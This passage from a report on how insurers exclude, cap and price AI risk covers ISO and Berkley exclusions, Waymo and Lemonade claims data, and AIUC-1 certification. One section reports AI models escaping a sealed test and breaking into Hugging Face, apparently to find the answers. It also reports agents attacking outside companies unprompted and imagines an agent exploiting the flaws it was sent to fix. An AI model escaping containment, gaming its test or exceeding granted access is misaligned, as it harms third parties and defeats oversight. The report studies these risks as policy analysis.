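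CG 40 47 is the broadest of the three. It excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes libel, slander and some copyright infringement in advertisements. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from a separate kind of cover, for harm caused by products a company has sold or work it has finished.

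All three define generative AI as any system that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses", such as text, images or code. A chatbot qualifies. A model that reads a loan application and returns a credit score might also qualify, if a score counts as a response. Software that only follows rules written by a programmer would not, because it has not learned from data.

The words "arising out of" make the exclusion broad. The AI need not be the main cause of the harm, and the forms do not require that the policyholder used it. The insurance broker Gallagher warns construction companies that CG 40 47 may apply when AI is only one contributing factor. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

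None of the AI forms mentions human supervision, although ISO's new assault exclusion, in the same set of forms, also excludes claims that the policyholder was negligent in hiring, training, supervising or monitoring the attacker. A company whose employee carelessly approved an AI's output could therefore argue that ISO would have excluded careless supervision here too if it had meant to. The insurer would reply that the injury arose out of AI whether or not someone approved the output. US courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly, as the law firm Jones Day points out in *"A-Eye" on Coverage*. As of July 2026, there was still no leading case on how courts would interpret AI exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

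### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

Berkley wrote its exclusion for three other kinds of policy: directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability, which covers the mismanagement of employee benefit plans. It removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Because an allegation is enough, a defendant could lose coverage if the complaint mentions AI, even if no AI was involved.

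Berkley also defines AI more broadly than ISO does, to include systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The credit-scoring model would qualify whether or not a score counts as a response.

*The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth in the National Law Review, lists all the excluded claims. One exclusion applies to promises made by a chatbot, which describes the Air Canada case almost exactly. Another applies to failing to detect AI-generated material from someone else, so an accountant who accepted a client's AI-forged invoice might have no cover even if she never used AI herself.

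The exclusion also removes cover for claims over inadequate AI policies, procedures or training. Berkley need not pay, for example, if a customer sues a company for telling its reviewers to approve everything within nine seconds. A company loses this cover even if it trains its reviewers well and gives them plenty of time.

Other insurers have written somewhat narrower clauses. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one from a real policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the actual or alleged use of generative AI by the policyholder. Under that clause, a company might keep its cover if only its supplier had used AI, but reviewing its own system's output would not preserve it.

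### Caps on particular losses

Some insurers cover AI losses but cap what they will pay. Life Insurance International describes a QBE wording for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's AI account and use it at the company's expense. On a cyber policy worth up to $5 million, QBE would pay only about $250,000 for LLMjacking. If the criminals ran up a bill of $600,000, the company would have to pay the other $350,000 or so itself.

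QBE says it is "not retreating" from AI and that its changes add protection. It launched its LLMjacking cover in July 2025 as a new benefit, according to Carrier Management (2025). The customer gains $250,000 of cover if the old policy would not have covered stolen computing time, but loses up to $4.75 million of cover if the old policy would have paid in full.

Beazley drafted a cap on AI losses from regulatory breaches, but said it was still developing the wording and had not added it to any active policy. The caps at both insurers are roughly 10 percent of the policy's value, according to the documents and brokers behind the report, though QBE's LLMjacking example works out at 5 percent. QBE has a lower cap of 2.5 percent of the policy limit for fines under the EU's AI Act, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. That would be $125,000 on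 a $5 million policy.

A British broker quoted in Insurance Business' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* had seen some cyber insurers offer AI cover up to the full policy limit and one or two cap it at about £250,000. Brokers worry that insurers will extend these caps to more kinds of AI loss. So far the reported caps depend on the kind of loss, such as a theft or a fine, not on whether a person supervised the AI.

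### One claim under each wording

Suppose a property management company uses a generative AI agent to rank tenants' repair requests. A tenant reports a loose balcony railing, the agent ranks the request as routine, and a week later she falls. She claims $2 million for her injuries. The building's owner also sues the company for negligent management, claiming $400,000 in lost rent. An employee may or may not have approved the agent's ranking.

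The table assumes that the policy limits are high enough and ignores deductibles.

| Policy | Agent acted alone | Employee approved |
|---|---|---|
| General liability, no mention of AI | Pays the tenant's $2 million | Pays the tenant's $2 million |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Pays nothing | Probably pays nothing |
| General liability with CG 40 48 | Pays the tenant's $2 million | Pays the tenant's $2 million |
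| Products and completed operations with CG 35 08 | Does not cover this kind of claim | Does not cover this kind of claim |
| Errors and omissions, no mention of AI | May refuse the owner's $400,000 | May pay the owner's $400,000 |
| Errors and omissions with Berkley's exclusion | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Cyber with the QBE or Beazley caps | Caps do not apply | Caps do not apply |

CG 35 08 would matter if a contractor had used AI to design the railing and the tenant sued the contractor after the job was finished. The cyber caps are irrelevant because nobody stole anything and no regulator imposed a fine.

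The employee's approval makes a clear difference only under the ordinary errors and omissions policy, which insurers designed to cover professional mistakes by people. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, summarise a report by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The association suggests that an underwriter may cover a person's failure to notice an AI's error, but will not cover a loss caused by a fault in the customer's own systems or software, which would generally fall under an IT or cyber policy.

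On this approach, the employee is valuable because her mistake is insurable, even if she never catches an error. If she approves every ranking without reading it, the company can describe the resulting losses as human failures, and it has a better chance of being paid than if it had no reviewer. A nominal reviewer could therefore help the company collect on its insurance as well as shield it from liability. An insurer could argue that the real cause was a system that gave her no time to check.

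The Lloyd's report also raises the problem of repeated errors. Suppose the agent's mistake costs fifty building owners $40,000 each, and the company has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for each claim. If the insurer treats the losses as fifty claims, each falls below the deductible and the company bears the entire $2 million. If the insurer treats them as one claim, the insurer pays about $1 million. The wording on grouping claims can therefore matter as much as an AI exclusion.

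### Filing, approving and attaching a form

An exclusion changes a customer's cover only when the insurer attaches it to that customer's policy. Before that, the insurer files the form with a state regulator, which approves it or lets it take effect. Reports on how far the exclusions have spread often confuse these three stages.

CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine and Great American. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information, state regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

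In another count, regulators approved just over 41 percent of filings between January and late April, about half the rate in the first count, and rejected less than 1 percent. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", a trade association for independent insurance agents, describes the data, which come from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. The two counts cover different filings, and many in the second may have been awaiting a decision. Some states also let insurers use a form without waiting for approval. Both counts suggest that regulators rarely refuse filings. When they did, they objected to overly broad language, missing definitions of generative AI or conflicts with new state laws.

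The largest count of generative AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of these exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The title of Rosanes' later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), is misleading because these are records of filings, not policies. One insurer that filed three forms in 40 states could account for 120 records without attaching any of the forms to a policy. A single record could also affect thousands of customers.

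Insurers have reasons to file forms they may never use. The Big "I" calls such a form a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer might save for high-risk customers. AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusion but wanted the option because it expected AI claims to become more common. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

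Others expected faster adoption. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the specialist insurer Testudo, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo stood to gain from wide adoption because it sells cover to companies that lose it under those exclusions. The prediction seems to have been wrong, at least about timing, since Trout and colleagues estimated that most exposure to AI agents was still in silent coverage in March. But most commercial policies last a year, so by January 2027 almost every customer will have reached a renewal at which its insurer could add an exclusion.

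The first customers to lose cover may lose it only for very large claims. Insuraviews found that about 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which start paying once a company has used up its main policy. If the property manager had $1 million of ordinary cover and an AI exclusion only in its umbrella policy, it would pay half of the tenant's $2 million claim itself. Such a company has a strong reason to prevent very large losses from AI but little reason to worry about small ones.

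### Why insurers want the exclusions

Insurers have few past AI claims from which to estimate future ones. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market in 2025 and acknowledged that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks.

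Past AI losses also vary enormously. CSIS compares the C$812 Air Canada owed over its chatbot with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer could learn very little about its next claim from an average of such losses. Mosaic, an insurer that covers some AI-enhanced software, refuses to cover large language models such as ChatGPT and calls their outputs "a black box".

Insurers worry most about a single fault that produces many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's AI agent, but not an error by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The same problem can occur on a smaller scale within one company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective products before anyone notices, resulting in thousands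 of identical claims instead of one.

A blanket exclusion is a crude response to this concern, because it also removes cover for isolated mistakes that insurers could handle easily. Chubb takes a more precise approach, covering certain AI incidents but excluding events that could affect many customers at once. A careful human reviewer might still protect a company from some of the harm in such an event, but the insurer would not be paying for that harm under this kind of clause, so it would have no reason to lower the premium of a company that employs one.

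Lam argues that exclusions help customers too, because an insurer that cannot exclude an unfamiliar risk might refuse to insure the company at all. But insurers also compete for customers, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who represents clients in insurance disputes, points out that broad exclusions make a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI. Some insurers may prefer to cover the risk and charge for it.

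### What policyholders' representatives object to

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, told investors on a call in October 2026 that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The small number of claims may mean that AI is less dangerous than insurers fear, but it also leaves them little evidence for setting prices. Doyle's colleague Nick Studer added that where AI is part of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle" from the other causes of a loss.

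In the balcony claim, the tenant fell because the railing was loose, because the agent ranked her request too low, and perhaps because a manager had cut the repair budget. A general liability policy covers the loose railing and the budget cut, but the CG 40 47 endorsement excludes the agent's error. The company and its insurer could spend years arguing over which cause determines coverage.

Hunton's lawyers object that Berkley's definition of AI would baffle most of the people who have to apply it, including brokers, claims handlers and judges. Policyholder Pulse, cited by PYMNTS, warns that broad exclusions could make some cover illusory, so that the customer pays for protection it can hardly ever use. This objection is strongest for a company that uses AI in almost everything it does. These lawyers represent policyholders and have an interest in disputing exclusions, but the wording is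 plainly broad.

Companies can also negotiate policy wordings. Jones Day advises them to seek the removal of phrases such as "arising out of" and to ask for exceptions for incidental AI use and negligence. A negligence exception would restore cover if an employee carelessly approved the agent's ranking. It might also restore cover if a manager carelessly let the agent act alone, so an insurer that agreed to it would give up much of the exclusion.

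According to Fenwick, checking for a clause headed "artificial intelligence" isn't enough. An insurer can narrow its cover by changing a definition, and the customer may discover this only after making a claim. A company cannot respond to a cost it doesn't know about, so these changes are unlikely to make it keep a reviewer.

### Agents that cause losses without a hacker

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies without being told to. These incidents caused no reported damage, but they exposed a gap in cyber insurance.

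Most cyber policies pay after a security event, such as an outsider breaking into a network or an employee stealing data. For a victim like Hugging Face, an intrusion by an AI is much like one by a human. The case is harder when a company's own agent causes the loss using access the company gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and the agent's access may have been authorised at the start.

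Whether a policy covers losses caused by an AI agent can depend on how it defines "user". CSIS describes advice to corporate security chiefs to check whether their policies limit the term to employees and contractors. If so, the insurer may not have to pay for what an agent did. Ropes & Gray says a policy that covers a break-in to an AI system may not cover the misuse that follows, such as harmful content published in the company's name.

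MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their cyber policies in August 2026. Most were clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE says it will still pay if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley says it is developing new cover.

Some insurers, however, are discussing narrower exclusions. One would exclude losses that a single AI model causes at many companies. Another concerns an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision on its own, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. The agent that ranked the loose railing as routine would fit that description. If insurers adopted the second exclusion, a company might keep its cover by requiring a person to approve the decision, since the agent would no longer have made it autonomously. ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents in July.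 Depending on how ISO defines an agent, these could be the first standard forms to treat supervised and unsupervised AI differently.

### Whether a reviewer restores any cover

The three published Verisk forms and Berkley's exclusion make no exception for human review. A contractor whose estimator checks every figure in an AI-drafted estimate can lose the same cover as one who sends it out unread. The exclusions may discourage a company from using AI at all, but once it uses AI on a job, removing the reviewer does not reduce its cover any further.

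An exclusion may still give a company a reason to keep a human reviewer, because the company must pay for its own mistakes. Suppose the property manager's AI causes $100,000 of expected claims a year, and a careful reviewer costs $50,000 and prevents $60,000 of them. If an old policy covers all the claims and the insurer ignores review when it sets the premium, the reviewer saves the company nothing. Under the CG 40 47 exclusion, she saves it $60,000, or $10,000 more than she costs. As in Shavell's model, this incentive works only if the company has enough assets to pay the claims.

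An insurer could instead restore cover for any decision a person had approved. The company would then have a reason to employ a reviewer, but not necessarily a careful one. If a nominal reviewer cost $5,000 a year, hiring her would bring the whole $100,000 of expected claims under cover. The company would have no reason to spend $50,000 on a careful reviewer unless the insurer charged less for better review.

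*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should reward good practice instead of excluding AI. Some underwriters have started to ask for evidence of good practice. Francis-Pike and colleagues describe questionnaires about acceptable use, staff training and human-in-the-loop procedures, and expect the answers to affect premiums and terms. Insuraviews expects insurers to use some blanket AI exclusions and others that restore cover for "disclosed and auditable" AI use. A record of who approved an AI's action might satisfy that condition even if that person had read nothing before approving it.

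## Claims data and premiums for automated decisions

An insurer that doesn't exclude AI losses has to decide what to charge for them. For driverless taxis, it can compare crashes and claims with those of human drivers, and the taxis do better. AI agents that answer customers or move money have produced few claims, so specialist insurers have started to base premiums partly on tests of the agents.

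### Waymo's claims over 25 million miles

The most complete public claims record for an automated system comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes how the company and Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, counted liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. People file liability claims when they think another party should pay for their loss, so these claims roughly indicate how many crashes were Waymo's fault.

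For comparison, Swiss Re used its records of more than 500,000 claims from more than 200 billion miles of human driving, adjusted by zip code.

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo also had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021 with features such as automatic emergency braking.

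With so few claims, luck could have affected the result. If the human figures are right and claims occur independently, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 99 percent for injury claims and from about 78 to 95 percent for property damage claims. Even the low end of either range is a large improvement.

The cost of these claims is less certain. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results, and more could have arrived later, because injured people often have two years to sue. Waymo also has an interest in the findings, and it chooses where and when its taxis operate. The human baseline is imperfect too, because car insurers usually classify drivers by where they live, so a suburban commuter's crash in the city centre may count towards the suburb.

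No newer claims study on this scale seems to have appeared. The October 2026 paper *Where ADS Crashes Differ* still cites the 2024 study for its claims evidence. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, about eight times the distance the 2024 study covers.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. It was published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Jergler (2026), in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, reports that the rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Overall, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer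 injury crashes.

Waymo's reduction in crashes is smaller than its reduction in claims, probably because a good driver can't prevent every crash that other people cause. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often than cars driven by humans. Of these two kinds of crash, an insurer mostly pays liability claims for those in which the car it insures hits another from behind.

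These results apply only to Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only operator whose published mileage IIHS could use. An insurer asked to cover another company's taxis can see some of their crashes but can't calculate how many happen per mile.

### How a good record changes the price

Suppose an insurer is quoting for a taxi fleet that will drive 25.3 million miles. A property claim costs $6,000 on average and an injury claim $50,000. (These costs and the loadings below are invented, but the numbers of claims come from the Swiss Re study.)

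| Fleet | Expected claims | Premium loading | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | $1.77 million | 40% | $2.48 million |
| Driverless, no claims record | $1.77 million, assumed | 100% | $3.54 million |
| Driverless, with Waymo's record | $0.15 million | 100% | $0.31 million |

If the software has no claims record, the insurer assumes that it drives like a person and charges extra in case that assumption is wrong. Removing the drivers then adds about $1.1 million to the premium, so insurance discourages automation. With Waymo's record, removing them saves about $2.2 million, even though the insurer still adds the extra charge. A fleet that kept its drivers would then pay more for both insurance and wages.

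This saving could disappear if driverless cars occasionally cause very expensive injuries. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its taxi dragged. One $10 million claim every 100 million miles would add $2.5 million to this fleet's expected claims, making the fleet more expensive to insure than the human drivers. A fleet with that risk would still have a 78 percent chance of completing 25.3 million miles without such a claim, so the Swiss Re study can't rule out that level of risk.

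When a human driver causes a severe injury, the insurer usually owes no more than the policy limit, which is often low. Operators of driverless vehicles may have to carry much more cover. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), 38 US states have liability coverage rules for autonomous vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California.

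Insurers want to know what claims cost as well as how often they occur. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurers, wants credible data on frequency, severity, causes and repair costs before its members charge different premiums for automated miles.

Even a long record may say little about a particular city. Actuaries often estimate a risk by combining its own record with the average for a larger group:

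$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{own record} + (1 - Z) \times \text{group average}$$

The credibility weight, *Z*, is close to 1 when the risk's own record is reliable and close to 0 when it isn't. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) used a more elaborate version of this method to analyse 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. The weights for individual cities were only 0.12 to 0.46.

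Jang's data average 5.6 crashes per million miles, including many minor ones. If one city had only 3, the simple formula would give an estimate of 4.4 with the highest weight on that city's data and 5.3 with the lowest, so the operator would get only part of the credit for its good record there. Jang also points out that each software release can change the risk abruptly, so a car's past crashes may partly reflect software it no longer uses.

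Browning (2026), in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, reports that Allianz Partners will help develop fleet and liability cover for Waymo's planned European service, starting in Germany. The companies haven't said what the cover will cost.

Robots that lack the claims record of conventional machines can cost more to insure. PYMNTS reports that the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine planned to launch cover for AI robots in November 2026, at premiums about 20 percent above those for conventional industrial cover. The policy would also pay for replacement workers or rented robots, so the higher price doesn't necessarily mean Tokio Marine expects more accidents.

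### Lemonade's half-price miles

In January 2026 the digital insurer Lemonade offered to cut its per-mile rate by about 50 percent for Tesla owners while Full Self-Driving (FSD) was switched on. The offer started in Arizona and then expanded to Oregon. Lemonade (2026) told shareholders that its prices would fall further as the technology became safer. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, as Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) notes.

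Tesla shares vehicle data that lets Lemonade distinguish miles driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD) from miles driven by humans, according to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026). Lemonade says the data show a much lower risk with FSD on, but InsideEVs found it unclear what data Lemonade based this on.

Lemonade's own claims record is probably limited. Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q4 Net Loss of $21.7M as Customer Count Grows* (2026) reports about $187 million in premium for Lemonade's entire car business. At $2,000 a car, that would be fewer than 100,000 cars, only some of them Teslas. Electrek reports that Tesla's own insurance business, which should know at least as much about FSD, offers a discount of at most 10 percent. The two companies' discounts may apply to different parts of the bill, but the gap is still a reason for caution.

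A low claims rate with FSD on doesn't prove that FSD prevents crashes, because drivers choose when to use it. Suppose FSD makes no difference to safety on motorways or city roads, and a driver covers 8,000 motorway miles a year, with expected claims of 2 cents a mile, and 2,000 city miles at 8 cents. If she uses FSD for 90 percent of her motorway miles and 20 percent of her city miles, her expected claims are about 2.3 cents a mile with it on and 6 cents with it off.

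| | Motorway miles | City miles | Expected claims per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD on | 7,200 | 400 | 2.3 cents |
| FSD off | 800 | 1,600 | 6.0 cents |

Miles driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD) appear 61 percent cheaper to insure, although the software hasn't prevented any crashes. A similar error can arise if drivers take over just before a crash and the insurer records it as having happened under human control.

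The insurer may not need to know why those miles are cheaper. If FSD miles are mostly motorway miles, it can charge less for them and still cover its claims. But the discount may change how people drive. If this driver starts using FSD everywhere, the average cost of her FSD miles rises from 2.3 to 3.2 cents, and the insurer's old estimate is too low. To find out whether the software itself reduces risk, Lemonade would have to compare similar drivers on similar roads at similar times.

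Drivers who get the discount must still supervise the car, and they can bear most of the blame for a crash, as in the Benavides case. Lemonade is therefore insuring the software and human supervision together, so a good claims record wouldn't show that the software could drive safely alone.

For most drivers, the saving alone is unlikely to justify paying for FSD. InsideEVs reported in January that a subscription cost $99 a month, or $1,188 a year. To recover that at half price, a driver would need to cover miles that would otherwise cost $2,376 a year in per-mile charges. The discount is more likely to encourage people who already have FSD to use it more.

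The offer was still running in October 2026, when PYMNTS put the discount at about 50 percent. Kavout, an investment site, reports that Lemonade has since extended it to older Teslas running a lighter version of FSD, with a 30 percent discount. If so, Lemonade is pricing different versions of the software separately.

### Insurance for AI agents

Insurers of AI agents have no data on human errors comparable to the data from 200 billion miles of human driving. Companies rarely record how often their employees give customers bad advice, and many errors never become claims.

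A few specialists sell affirmative coverage anyway. Trout and colleagues describe two common forms of it. Some insurers add coverage to existing policies, often with sublimits, and others sell separate policies for losses such as false statements, data leaks and copyright infringement. The separate policies offer limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues call the available products expensive and often narrow, and say the largest companies will need limits ten to a hundred times higher.

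Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. If a developer promises that its fraud detector will catch 95 percent of fraudulent payments, for example, Munich Re can cover what the developer owes if the system falls short. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay for losses if the model's performance later deteriorates. Munich Re, Armilla and the specialist insurer Testudo do not appear to publish standard price lists.

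Under a performance guarantee, a human reviewer may make no difference to the premium. For example, an insurer that pays when a fraud detector's own accuracy falls below 95 percent must pay even if an employee catches the fraudulent payments the detector missed. The reviewer is more valuable under a liability policy, because there is no claim unless someone suffers a loss, and the reviewer can prevent that loss.

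The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance with certification. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, safety and reliability. For example, it addresses false statements by calling for filters that check whether the source material supports an answer. Outside auditors examine the evidence each year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", and that insurers can often require customers to take particular precautions.

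### ElevenLabs' insured voice agents

ElevenLabs makes software that companies use to build voice agents that answer customers' calls, schedule appointments and make sales. In February 2026, it announced that it was the first company to have an insurance policy based on AIUC-1 for its voice agents, and said customers could now insure agents "just like any other employee" (ElevenLabs, 2026).

To earn the certificate, ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Many of the tests simulated attacks or known failures, such as a caller trying to trick an agent into ignoring its instructions. ElevenLabs says the results confirmed that the agents were robust, but it didn't publish the number of failures. It also didn't name the insurer or disclose the policy's limit, exclusions or price.

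Even a perfect score would leave uncertainty about rare errors. If ElevenLabs divided the tests equally, each category would have about 417. An agent that passed all 417 could still have a true failure rate of about 0.7 percent, at the standard 95 percent confidence limit. That would be around 700 failures in 100,000 similar calls. The actual rate might be much lower because real callers are usually less hostile than the testers, but callers may also ask questions the testers never considered.

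ElevenLabs relies on tests before launch, instructions that restrict what the agent may say, and software that can end an unsafe conversation automatically, rather than having a person approve what the agent says. Other software evaluates every call and flags problems. An insurer that accepts these safeguards makes it easier for a company to automate calls without human approval.

The certificate doesn't automatically cover everything a customer builds with ElevenLabs' software. The company says customers' agents can be up to 75 percent of the way to certification because the platform already includes many of the safeguards. One customer took four weeks to certify an agent that answers property enquiries around the clock. That customer might supply its own property records and decide what the agent may promise, so its risks could differ greatly from those of a clinic using the same software.

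### Whether human approval lowers the premium

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about human oversight and offer discounts for effective safeguards. But no insurer appears to have published a discount for requiring human approval of an AI agent's decisions.

Other kinds of insurance suggest how large a discount might be. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers give up to 25 percent off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. A 25 percent discount would cover the pay of a reviewer who costs $60,000 a year only if the undiscounted premium were at least $240,000, or $150,000 with a 40 percent discount. A small company with a $20,000 premium wouldn't hire a reviewer for the discount, though she might still prevent losses that the policy doesn't cover.

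A company may also get the same discount more cheaply with a technical limit, such as a rule that stops an agent from issuing refunds above $500. An insurer can test such a rule more easily than it can test a reviewer's attention. Insurers that base premiums on tests may therefore favour technical limits over human approval, even where careful reviewers would prevent more harm.

### The case for pricing by tests

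*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, argues that insurers can't wait for enough claims to accumulate. In their view, the models will have changed by the time there are enough old claims to analyse. They want insurers to estimate each part of the expected loss from current evidence:

- **How often the system fails.** Testers give it realistic tasks and count the errors.
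- **How much a failure could cost.** Testers attack the system to find the worst thing they can make it do. Insurers combine this with the cost of similar human mistakes.
- **How much the customer uses it.** The insurer measures activity directly, for example through data from the company that supplies the model.

Suppose testers give the airline's refund system 5,000 realistic requests, and it wrongly refuses 10. If the airline handles 100,000 requests a year and each error costs $500, the expected annual loss is $100,000. Another airline with the same revenue might use the system for only 5,000 requests a year, with an expected loss of $5,000. An insurer that set premiums by revenue would charge both airlines the same premium.

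Trout and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The results varied widely, even though the models were similarly capable and about the same age. An insurer that relied on an industry average would miss those differences. Testing could reveal them, and a discount for the safer systems would give other developers a reason to improve.

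The case for continued monitoring relies partly on the example of anaesthesia. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthesiologists began pooling claims to learn what was harming patients, and insurers offered discounts of 15 to 25 percent to doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Insurance helped to improve safety, but the process relied on real claims and took decades, so it doesn't show that insurers can achieve the same result with simulated failures.

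The evidence from cyber insurance is also weaker than it looks. Trout and colleagues note that the quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios (the share of premiums paid out in claims) did far better than the market as a whole, and they credit part of the difference to stricter underwriting and advice to customers. But when insurers are ranked by their results, the top quarter will always look better, even if luck explains much of the gap. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 during a surge in ransomware, which could reflect better checks or just larger swings in a bad period.

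Several authors also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Three, including the lead author, Cristian Trout, work for AIUC, which sells the kind of certification and insurance the report recommends. Others work for insurers and brokers. The report discloses AIUC's conflict when it compares AIUC-1 with competing standards, and says other authors checked that comparison for fairness.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser is concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The customer chooses its auditor and which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

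AIUC's founders reply that certifying unsafe agents would cost them money, because their insurance business would suffer the losses. This distinguishes AIUC from a credit rating agency, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Kvist says "leading insurers" offer the cover, so other companies may bear some or most of the losses. Those insurers could protect themselves by running their own tests before accepting a certificate.

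### Models that change after the insurer tests them

Rapid change makes old claims data unreliable, and it can make tests unreliable too. Trout and colleagues say the length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy and by nearly 70 percent between AIUC's quarterly tests. A customer's own agent may change more slowly, but the customer can switch models, add tools or let the agent handle larger payments the day after a test.

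Frequent small errors are relatively easy to measure, but the losses that threaten an insurer are rare. AIUC's analysis of public data suggests that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by around 80 percent over that period. Trout and colleagues caution that these data are noisy and think the worst losses are getting larger. If so, an agent could become more expensive to insure even as it passes more of its tests.

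Insurers could limit this problem by covering only the version they tested and requiring another test after any major change. They could also monitor the agent continuously and suspend cover if its error rate rose. Lemonade has a simpler version of this problem because Tesla can update FSD while a policy is in force. Lemonade has promised lower prices if updates make the software safer, but an update could also make it less safe.

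For faults that affect many customers at once, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying AI model, including false statements as well as outages. They acknowledge that without detailed logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused an error. Under such a policy, an airline whose chatbot invented a refund rule might have to cover the loss itself, despite having bought insurance specifically for AI. Like other exclusions, this one would then give the airline a reason to keep an employee checking the chatbot's promises, regardless of its test scores.

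## Surveys and historical cases on whether uninsured risk slows a technology

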